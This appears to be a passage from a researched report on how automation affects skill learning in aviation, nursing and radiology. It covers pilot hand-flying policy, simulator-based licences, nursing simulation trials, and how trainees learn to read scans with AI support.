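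Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign that pilots lack manual flying skills. BEA's findings support that, but they point more to skills the co-pilots had never learned (never-skilling) than to skills they had lost (skill decay). Neither had ever trained in flight to control an aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, but at low altitude and knowing the warning was coming. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. The co-pilot at the controls was 32 and had started flying the Airbus A320 in 2004, straight after Air France's training course. BEA concluded that training did not make up for the absence of hand-flying at high altitude or for a lack of experience on conventional aircraft.

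The displays would have confused a better-prepared crew too. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen listed the consequences one after another, and the pilots had to guess the cause. The flight director's crossbars vanished and came back several times, at one point directing the pilot to raise the nose when it needed to be lowered. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Once the aircraft was falling, the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

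The BEA thought that startle could fairly easily explain the co-pilot's first hard pull on the controls, since the cruise had been quiet and he was already worried about the weather ahead. It found the continued pulling much harder to explain. The possibilities it listed included fixation on keeping the wings level, an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, and a mistaken belief that the aircraft was going too fast. Simulator sessions had not prepared the crew for surprise, because trainees more or less knew which failure was coming.

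BEA did not estimate how much each of these factors contributed, and they made each other worse. It also studied earlier cases in which crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This suggests that the design and the training contributed more to the accident than any weakness peculiar to these two pilots. Casner's simulator results support this, since fifteen of sixteen very experienced pilots came close to a stall when their airspeed readings failed.

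### Hand-flying with passengers on board

The FAA's 2022 circular, AC 120-123, applies Bainbridge's first remedy, reserved practice, to airlines. It recommends that airlines permit and encourage hand-flying on normal flights, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for an entire flight. Pilots should practise with different systems on and off, including with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all off. Turning off the flight director matters because Casner's team thought that following it by hand probably does too little to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp.

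The captain decides when to practise hand-flying, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and against monthly quotas unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Haslbeck and Hoermann showed that recent practice matters, but setting a quota would require knowing how many hours a month are enough. The FAA also asks airlines to give relief pilots, the extra crew on long flights, regular time at the controls because they may get little chance to fly by hand.

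None of this is legally binding, as the circular states. US rules do require airlines to train pilots to fly by hand in stalls and when airspeed readings are unreliable, but that training takes place in simulators.

Airlines have reasons to hesitate about letting pilots practise flying by hand on passenger flights. A pilot who is out of practice will fly less precisely, and the passengers have not agreed to be part of pilot training. Airlines also monitor flight data for deviations, which are more likely to show up when pilots fly by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report in the aviation training press, quotes survey respondents who said pilots strongly fear this. One respondent also observed that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. If that is common, a voluntary scheme would give too little practice to the less experienced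 pilots, who need it most.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about hand-flying than its American counterpart, the FAA. *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin EASA issued in June 2025, encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights. It notes that the FAA allows extensive hand-flying in normal operations, but EASA wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. EASA considered the safety concern too small to justify a binding directive.

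EASA lists altitude among its conditions, steering pilots away from the high altitudes where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, which is where airliners usually cruise. Reserved practice therefore does little to prepare pilots for the situation that the Air France co-pilots faced, and they depend on simulators for that.

There is little evidence on how many airlines follow the advice. The survey that Halldale reports covered training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Only 17 percent of the airlines kept hand-flying practice entirely in the simulator, and all the European airlines said they used both simulators and normal flights. About 30 percent of respondents admitted they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand.

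The survey responses are managers' descriptions of policy, from a small group of airlines that chose to answer, and they do not give the hours that pilots spend flying by hand. The European result also seems too favorable, because EASA found that policies across Europe range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, also described flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30 percent of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This is a sign of poor technique, though the landings that followed did not necessarily count as bad.

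Practicing on flights without passengers avoids part of the problem. In *Hands on*, King advises crews of business jets and turboprops to fly by hand on short repositioning trips in clear weather. Airlines have fewer such flights, and practice in clear weather with little traffic leaves out much of what makes an exception difficult to handle.

Pilots' organisations want more practice. The US pilots' union urges its members to fly by hand regularly, according to Flying's *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*. The European and international pilots' associations ask for training that preserves core skills as AI arrives, in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). Unions have an interest in keeping pilots necessary, but the European regulator, EASA, also found too little evidence in a three-year study that an airliner with one pilot could be as safe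 as one with two, as AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports. EASA was nevertheless moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation by September 2026, and developers were demonstrating cockpit systems in Cologne, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

### Pilots who learned with the automation on

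Aviation has good evidence about skill decay but very little about never-skilling, because pilots learn to fly by hand before they work with an airliner's automation. All sixteen of Casner's pilots said they had practised hand-flying a great deal, without an autopilot or flight director, when they first trained. Haslbeck and colleagues also describe flight school as a period of intensive hand-flying before any automation. None of these studies tested anyone who had started with the autopilot on, and a regulator would be unlikely to license such a person to carry passengers.

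The results for the short-haul first officers are still somewhat encouraging. They had left flight school less than five years earlier and had spent their careers in highly automated aircraft, but 28 of the 30 flew the approach within licensing limits. So new pilots do not need decades of manual flying to acquire this particular skill. Intensive training followed by several landings a week seems to be enough. The result does not show that the landings alone would have been enough, or that these first officers could have dealt with a failed altimeter.

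Pilots may also get less early training. Haslbeck and colleagues note that manufacturers and airlines aim to cut the compulsory hours of manual training with each new type of aircraft, to save effort. If they do, the condition that Casner's team attached to its findings will gradually stop being met.

Air France 447 is the closest case to never-skilling, because the co-pilots had to do by hand something that airline pilots no longer do in normal service. But it is a single accident with no comparison group, and the displays and the startle would have been difficult for any pilot. Navigation would be better to study. Researchers could have pilots who have used a moving map since their first lessons fly the same approach into Memphis without one, and compare their errors with those of pilots who learned with beacons and charts.

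## Simulators in place of real hours: pilot licences and nursing degrees

Regulators disagree about how much real flying beginners need before they join an airline crew. The United States requires up to 1,500 hours in the air. Other countries also accept the multi-crew pilot licence, whose holders learn mostly in simulators and may start work with fewer than 100 hours in real aircraft. Nursing schools face a similar choice between hospital wards and simulators, and researchers have compared the two in a randomised trial.

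### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The crew had let the aircraft slow down too far, and when the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. In 2010 Congress decided that first officers, the co-pilots who fly beside the captain, must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did. Until then they had needed only a commercial licence with an instrument rating, which a pilot could earn in as few as 190 hours. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the law into effect with these minimum flight hours:

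- 1,500 for most pilots
- 1,250 for pilots with a two-year degree in aviation
- 1,000 for pilots with a bachelor's degree in aviation
- 750 for military-trained pilots

New first officers must also take a course with simulator sessions and qualify on the type of airliner they will fly. The full 1,500 hours must include 100 at night and 75 on instruments, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an article from the US pilots' union. A pilot can therefore fly most of the 1,500 hours by day in good weather.

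Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the captain had about 3,400 and the first officer over 2,200, and notes that none of the accident investigators' 25 new recommendations concerned total flight time. The crew was flying through icing that night, and on the cockpit recording the first officer mentions having met very little of it in the 1,600 hours before joining Colgan.

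The FAA looked for a link between the hours requirement and accidents and found none. Only 7 of the 31 airline accidents it examined involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours, and it traced those to problems the new training would address. It put the cost of the certificate requirement at about $4 billion, after allowing for the lower hours required of graduates and military pilots, and identified no accident benefits. But seven accidents are too few to rule out a benefit. In three of the 31 accidents, neither pilot met the new minimum for their position, and the FAA's analysts thought more experience would have made a difference.

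The union points to the safety record. Perkinson reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the two decades before the law, and a fatality rate 99.8 percent lower between 2010 and 2024. The later period starts three years before airlines had to comply with the rule and leaves out two accidents in 2025. The law also brought stricter limits on working hours and better training in recovering from stalls, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the flight-hour rule. The union also has an interest in keeping pilots scarce, since scarcity has raised their pay.

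Its other argument is that passengers should not have to take part in a pilot's on-the-job training. But airlines had long relied on such training. Before the rule, a first officer who started with a few hundred hours flew more than 1,000 hours beside an experienced captain before being eligible for promotion. The FAA realised that pilots who arrived with 1,500 hours could skip this apprenticeship, so it also required 1,000 hours of airline experience before anyone becomes a captain. It reasoned that pilots best learn judgement and command by working under a captain who already has them. Young pilots mostly build the first 1,500 hours through whatever work they can find, often teaching other beginners.

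Researchers for the Aviation Accreditation Board International, which accredits college flying programmes, have studied how recruits with different backgrounds do in airline training. The latest study, *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020), uses the records of 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines. Among those who had either finished or left the course, 89 percent had completed it. The rate was 95.7 percent for recruits with 750 to 999 flight hours and 94 percent for those with 1,000 to 1,500, so recruits with more than 1,500 hours did worse. They also needed more extra training sessions. Once recruits were flying passengers under supervision, their total hours made no significant difference to how much supervision they needed.

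Flying more does not make people worse pilots, so other differences must explain this. Recruits could qualify with fewer than 1,500 hours only through the military or an approved degree, and many had recently been students. Only half of the recruits who had graduated more than 35 years earlier completed the course. The study cannot show how someone with 250 hours would do, because the law had already excluded such people. Two rounds from before the law did include them, but their results conflicted. Recruits with 501 to 1,000 hours needed less extra training than others in the first round and more in the second. The results are good evidence that hours above the minimum are a poor way to choose between recruits, but they don't show that the minimum could safely be much lower.

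In 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let it hire graduates of its own academy at 750 flight hours, arguing that its course resembled military training. Regional airlines supported the request and pilot groups opposed it (Werfelman, 2022, *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*). The FAA refused the request.

### A licence based on competence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, created the multi-crew pilot licence in 2006. Its officials thought counting hours was holding back better training. In *Bright Prospects* (Rosenkrans, 2014), one of them complained that minimum-hour rules encourage regulators to tinker with arbitrary numbers, on the logic that if 200 hours are safe, 250 must be safer.

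The multi-crew licence qualifies its holder only as a co-pilot, so students can start crew work early. Pilots with a traditional commercial licence are qualified to command an aircraft alone and learn crew work afterwards. The multi-crew course takes at least 240 hours, including simulator time and time spent monitoring the other pilot. The Flight Safety Foundation describes four phases, in which students learn basic flying in a single-engine aircraft, then instrument flying and crew work, then crew work in a larger turbine aircraft, and finally the airliner they will fly. Students move on when they can do what each phase requires.

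ICAO's first results covered 586 trainees, who averaged 286 hours of training, about 85 of them in real aircraft. One school passed 98 percent of its students at the final check, and the others passed all of theirs. These pass rates are less impressive than they sound, because ICAO did not collect figures on dropouts and the schools train people until they are ready to pass. Airlines also choose the students carefully. Lufthansa accepted about 9 percent of applicants. In *Timely Refinements* (Rosenkrans, 2014), one of its training managers said that students who get through line training turn out the same on either route, provided the older route also judges competence.

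The licence also postpones some of the real flying. Graduates flew an average of 105 flights of about an hour and a half each, or nearly 160 hours on an airliner in normal service, before their airlines considered them fully qualified. The US recruits in Smith and colleagues' study averaged 38 hours of supervised flying. Airlines differ in what they count, so the comparison is rough, but graduates of the simulator course seem to get much more of their early experience beside a captain. The US pilots' union objects to this, but it may be a better apprenticeship than hundreds of hours alone in a small aircraft.

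Some of the graduates' early difficulties came from gaps in the simulation. They had practised standard radio phrases by rote, and some struggled when real air traffic controllers used different wording. Others had trouble with their workload and, to ICAO's surprise, with monitoring the flight during cruise.

Pilots' unions worry more about basic flying. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, complained in *Multi-Crew Pilot License (MPL)* (2014) that students fly solo less, make fewer real landings and learn to manage automation at the expense of flying by hand. Tanja Harter, speaking for IFALPA at an ICAO meeting, argued that students learn from flying alone because their own lives are at stake. According to FlightGlobal, European pilots' unions said regulators should have tested the extra simulator time first and introduced it gradually. The unions' concern about basic flying fits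 the warning from Casner's team that pilots keep their hand-flying skills only if they mastered them in the first place.

The best data on this point come from *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL Training Pathways* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 months of flight recordings from 123 first officers with the multi-crew licence and 251 with traditional training, all at one airline. Those with the multi-crew licence had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer landings too far down the runway, and they did better on stall warnings. The airline did not assign pilots to the two routes at random, and the researchers compared rates per flight, so a few pilots with many such events could account for much of the difference. Still, the recordings are hard to reconcile with the claim that simulator-trained pilots cannot fly by hand. They show much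 less about how these pilots would diagnose an unfamiliar failure or how they will perform as captains. IFALPA asked in 2013 for data tracking graduates that far into their careers.

### Replacing half of a nurse's clinical hours

Nursing students traditionally learn by caring for patients under an instructor's supervision. In the 2000s, US schools began asking regulators to let them replace some of this time with simulation, partly because hospitals had too few places for students. Students on a ward may also spend much of their time watching or waiting for the instructor instead of practising.

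The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which represents the regulators, ran a trial to help them decide how much clinical time simulation could replace. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned students at ten nursing schools to three groups. One group could spend at most 10 percent of their clinical hours in simulation. In the other two, simulation replaced 25 or 50 percent. The students stayed in their groups for two years, and 666 completed the study.

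At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in instructors' ratings of their clinical competence, scores on a 150-question knowledge test, or pass rates for the national licensing exam. The researchers then followed the graduates into their first jobs, where managers rated their competence and readiness after six weeks, three months and six months. Again, there were no significant differences.

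The simulations were well run, and the result may depend on that. A school that leaves students alone with a mannequin should not expect the same result. Each school in the study had a dedicated team that attended three training sessions. Members practised leading debriefings, and experienced teachers from simulation centres checked that they did it well. Team leaders kept checking during the study. The schools used scenarios from a common curriculum, with clear learning goals and a problem to solve. Usually two students played nurses, another played a relative and the rest watched, while an instructor assessed the two nurses. The whole group then had a structured debriefing. Every school also started with licensing pass rates at or above the national average.

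The trial also did not test simulation without patients, because even the 50 percent group spent half its clinical time in real care. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the methods are equally good, especially for rare situations that few of the new nurses would have met in six months. A later review by Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, covered 42 comparisons and found simulation at least comparable to teaching with patients, but none of the studies measured patient outcomes or nurses' long-term performance.

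### Transfer, fidelity and surprise

Transfer is the effect of training in one setting on performance in another. Flight instructors can measure it by the real hours a simulator saves. If beginners need *Y*₀ hours in an aircraft to reach a standard, but only *Y*₁ hours after *X* hours in a simulator, the transfer ratio is (*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)/*X*. For example, if five simulator hours reduce the flying from ten hours to seven, the ratio is 0.6. If simulation replaced half of the nurses' clinical hours one for one with no loss, the ratio would be 1. The ratio tends to fall as simulator hours add up, because trainees have already learned most of what the simulator can teach, so a good result from replacing 50 percent of real hours does not guarantee a good result at 90 percent.

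Transfer can also be negative. An ICAO official warned that pilots who learn to recover from an upset in a small aircraft may pick up techniques that are wrong for a large one.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real task. European Union (2026) rules require makers of flight simulators to have data, including flight-test data, confirming that the simulator handles like the aircraft. But a simulator that copies the handling almost perfectly can still leave students unprepared for real air traffic controllers. Learners need fidelity mainly in the features that guide their decisions. Kellman's exercises taught people to read instruments without a moving cockpit.

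Even a realistic simulator teaches less if the learner knows what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly practised: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both as they had practised it and without warning, in less predictable circumstances. They responded well and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the surprise versions were less appropriate and varied widely.

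Announced drills teach pilots to carry out a response, but unannounced ones also make them notice and identify the problem first, which the Air France 447 crew failed to do. Varying the scenarios also helps, because pilots who always see a failure at the same point in the same flight can memorise the sequence without learning which signs matter. Pilots trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios have coped better with an unfamiliar surprise than pilots trained predictably. Instructors should also include sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so that pilots don't learn to expect a failure every time. No simulator session can quite recreate the months of uneventful flying that come before a real failure.

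### Simulated clients and AI-generated cases

Simulation can teach judgement and conversation as well as physical skills. The nursing schools used actors and role play alongside mannequins, including for mental health care. But it is harder to know whether a simulation is accurate outside aviation. Engineers can compare a simulated wing with a real one, but nobody has equally good data on how a frightened patient or a dishonest client will behave. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they do not know about. Even known rare events are particularly hard to simulate, because the designer has to know how they look at the start, when they may closely resemble an ordinary case.

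The instructor also needs to know the right answer. Flight simulator instructors know which instrument failed because they chose it, and a library of old scans can include the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. A law firm can build a practice contract with a hidden trap and see who finds it. Grading a trainee's advice on whether to settle a lawsuit is much harder, because experienced lawyers may disagree and the outcome depends partly on luck.

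Language models have made simulated clients much cheaper, because they can play as many different clients as a learner wants. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie and colleagues randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with an AI patient, either alone or with AI feedback that suggested better replies and explained them. The group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. The group without it did not improve on these skills and became less empathetic. This fits the nursing trial's emphasis on debriefing. Models have improved a great deal since the study, which should make the patients more convincing, but learners would still need feedback. The study covered a short period of practice and did not follow the counsellors into work with real clients.

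AI-generated cases have a further weakness as training for exception handlers. Exceptions are often cases that the AI misinterprets, and a similar system writing the practice cases may leave out those same situations. It may also mark a correct but unusual answer as wrong. Trainers can reduce the risk by starting from real incidents in which the AI failed and someone later established the cause. They can then give a model that cause and have it vary the details, so that it doesn't have to work out the answer itself. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. Other organisations could do the same if they kept good records of their systems' failures, but a school or a small firm would depend on larger companies to share theirs.

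## Radiologists learning to read scans alongside AI

Hospitals already have the records needed for good practice cases. They store every scan, and a later biopsy or follow-up scan often shows whether the first reading was right. But radiologists have learned mainly from ordinary daily work. In the United States, they spend a year in general clinical training after medical school, then four years as radiology residents, and often another year in one specialty.

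A resident drafts a report on a scan and goes over it with a senior radiologist, called an attending, who corrects and signs it. The attending's corrections are the resident's feedback. After about a year, residents start to cover nights, when in many hospitals they read emergency scans alone. Other doctors may act on their preliminary reports before an attending checks them in the morning. A study of 225,628 brain, head and spine examinations at one academic centre, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, found 978 modified reports. Residents missed or misread more than fellows, who have finished residency and are specialising, and they more often missed findings including new bleeding and new strokes.

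Most scans are unremarkable. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) quotes the example of a resident who sees 30 cases in a day, 29 of them routine. At that pace, a resident who works 220 days a year would read about 26,000 scans in four years. This is a rough estimate, because an MRI scan takes much longer to read than a chest X-ray.

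Teaching time was already shrinking before AI became common. Between 2008 and 2020, the share of cases that US teaching radiologists read with a trainee fell by 19 percent while their workload grew, according to Applied Radiology's *As Workloads Increase, Radiologists Participate in Less Resident Training*.

### What AI does in the reading room

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes AI systems that can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, including some that suggest a diagnosis or write a preliminary interpretation. According to Dark Daily, a system at Northwestern University drafts the report before a radiologist has looked at the scan. Of these tasks, drafting comes closest to replacing residents, because they used to write the first draft.

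Flagging takes away less of the work. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every alert.

AI can also sort scans by risk, so people spend less time on those that look normal. Letting AI clear a scan without a radiologist looking at it is a much bigger step. European law treats medical imaging AI as high-risk, and *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) predicts that the law's requirements will affect how fast autonomous reporting spreads. Most radiology departments also lack the staff to keep checking the AI tools they already run. Wu adds that some hospitals use AI in their daily work while others have little or none. Reliable figures on how many residents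 train with each kind of tool are hard to find.

For trainees, the timing of the AI's result matters as much as the tool itself. A department can have trainees commit to an answer before they see the result, or show it to them from the start. If the AI clears scans by itself, trainees may never see them.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The best-known experiment on what happens when the AI is wrong dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

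| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. A department that judged its trainees only by their results with a reliable AI could easily overlook how much they still had to learn.

The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how well the same people would have done without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures may not carry over to daily practice. Three wrong suggestions in ten is a lot for a product a hospital would buy, but errors that frequent should have made the readers more suspicious, and they still followed many of the wrong suggestions.

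Later experiments also found that beginners are the most easily misled. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77 percent of cases when the estimate was accurate and in 45 percent when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, wrong estimates lowered their score from 92 to 48 percent. Residents in their last two years, who had all finished a rotation in breast imaging, scored about 90 percent either way. Each group had only ten residents, and they read text instead of images.

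*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both with and without the AI.

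Experience therefore seems to protect people from being misled by AI, though only partly in Dratsch's experiment. Dratsch's very experienced readers had almost certainly learned to read mammograms without AI, so it is unclear whether ten years of reading with AI would protect future radiologists equally well.

However, people don't always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a person gave the first opinion on a mammogram, and a second reader followed. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (81 percent, compared with 85 percent when a person did), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

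### Committing to an answer first

Wu's remedy is for trainees to interpret the scan before they see the AI's reading. They can then compare their reasoning with the AI's and investigate any disagreement. Residents seem to like this order. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents in Italy scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with the AI's score available on request and 50 with it always displayed. Most said afterwards that they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own view, and none wanted to work without AI.

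In the pilot, the residents made smaller errors with AI and agreed with each other more. On a scale from 0 to 18, the expert radiologists considered an error of up to 2 points acceptable. When the AI was wrong by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than 3 points, they mostly stopped following it. The resilience to AI errors that Savardi and colleagues describe therefore applied mainly to obvious errors.

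The pilot did not test whether residents learn more by committing to their own reading before seeing the AI's score. They could open the score whenever they liked, and nobody tested them later without it. The case for reading first rests mostly on the general value of quick, accurate feedback. The AI's answer is quick but may be wrong, so trainees still need an attending or a confirmed diagnosis to check their readings. Reading first also saves the hospital no time on that scan, because the trainee still does the whole reading.

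### Never seeing the scans that AI has cleared

A large Swedish trial called MASAI shows how much AI can reduce radiologists' reading. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial, a commercial AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Screening with AI reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and detected 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

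*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

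These are strong results for patients, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. But the trial did not study trainees. It ran in 2021 and 2022, and most of its radiologists had presumably learned to read scans before such systems arrived, so it has the same limitation that Bainbridge saw in plants run by former manual operators.

The Swedish MASAI trial did not let the AI clear any mammogram alone, but it removed the second reading for all except those with the highest risk score. Second readings can also help train beginners. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, on the British service, suggests starting newly qualified readers as second readers who can see the first reader's opinion, because they would learn from it. Under the Swedish rule, these beginners would see only the highest-risk mammograms. In the trial's interim results, about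 one in 14 of these showed cancer, compared with about 6 per 1,000 among all women screened with AI, according to The Hospitalist.

A stronger filter would let trainees see the same number of cancers in fewer scans. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 scans show cancer and that a trainee should see 100 cancers before working alone. The trainee must then read 20,000 scans. If an AI clears the 60 percent of scans with the lowest risk and never clears a cancer, the same 100 cancers are among the remaining 8,000 scans. The trainee then sees a cancer once in 80 scans instead of once in 200, and can reach 100 in two-fifths of the time if each scan takes as long as before.

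The filter saves the trainee a lot of reading, but it leaves only 7,900 scans without cancer, and these are unrepresentative because each had some feature that kept the AI from clearing it. Without the 12,000 plainly normal scans, the trainee has much less chance to learn how widely healthy people differ. If the hospital used the filter to improve training instead of shortening it, the trainee could still read 20,000 scans and would see 250 cancers, but this would require scans from 50,000 patients.

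### How often disease appears

The frequency of disease also affects how people search. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

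Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among breast radiologists in 2013. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

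When AI removes low-risk scans, disease becomes more common among those that remain. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling something abnormal. The shift could help patients, because readers who expect cancer miss less of it, though they may also raise more false alarms. The MASAI trial found no increase in false alarms, which is reassuring about radiologists who already have experience with unfiltered lists.

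A trainee who has only read filtered lists might have more trouble after moving to a hospital without AI. In the example above, cancer would be less than half as common there, and the trainee would probably call back too many healthy women at first. The trainee's threshold for calling women back should adjust with time, but learning the ordinary variation that the filter had hidden may take longer.

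The hardest job would be catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI in the same example wrongly clears 5 of the 100 cancers, an auditor would have to find those five among 12,000 cleared scans, or one in 2,400. People are most likely to miss targets when they are very rare, and trainees who never received cleared scans would have had no practice at finding them. Departments could borrow the method that Evans and colleagues used and slip known cancers into the cleared scans, which would keep auditors alert and measure how many they miss.

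### What trainees can do without the AI

Many studies measure how trainees perform while using AI. In Singapore, for example, senior residents' detection of cancers on mammograms rose from 55 to 64 percent with AI, while consultants gained only 2 points, according to *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. Such results show that AI helps trainees, but not whether they learned anything. To find that out, researchers have to test the trainees without AI afterward, and few have done so.

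The most careful test is *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees, who were novices at reading scans, attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether each of 30 CT scans showed lung cancer. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the harmless cases. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

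In the first experiment, trainees who saw the AI's markings and risk estimates only during the workshop later judged 71.0 percent of the scans correctly without help, compared with 67.8 percent for trainees who never had AI. In the second experiment, one group used the AI on the first 15 scans and read the last 15 without it. They scored 87.7 percent on the last 15, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had worked alone throughout. Using the AI on real cases therefore made trainees better at working without it, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

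The trainees also judged the scans for themselves while they had the AI, disagreeing with 76 percent of its wrong classifications and only 14 percent of its correct ones. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did much worse. The trainees in China knew that the AI could be wrong, and the best performers won money, so they had good reasons to look at the scan themselves. The whole scan also stayed visible next to the AI's estimate, which He and colleagues think helped trainees connect what they saw with the likely answer. A system that produces a finished report might not have this effect.

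Two results were less favourable. In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI only while judging the scans were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught 71 percent of the cancers, compared with 79 percent for those without it. Trainees who had the AI only during the workshop made the same mistakes as each other more often than their accuracy would predict, so a second opinion from someone taught the same way would be worth less.

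The experiments were short, and half the scans showed cancer. They show that AI can help people who are just starting to learn to read scans, but they can't show what happens to someone who reads with AI every day for four years.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reviews a randomised study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two earlier studies of medical students learning to read X-rays. In one, students who practised with AI on 100 cases got better at finding hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. Students in the other practised on only 15 chest X-rays and did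 no better than the control group.

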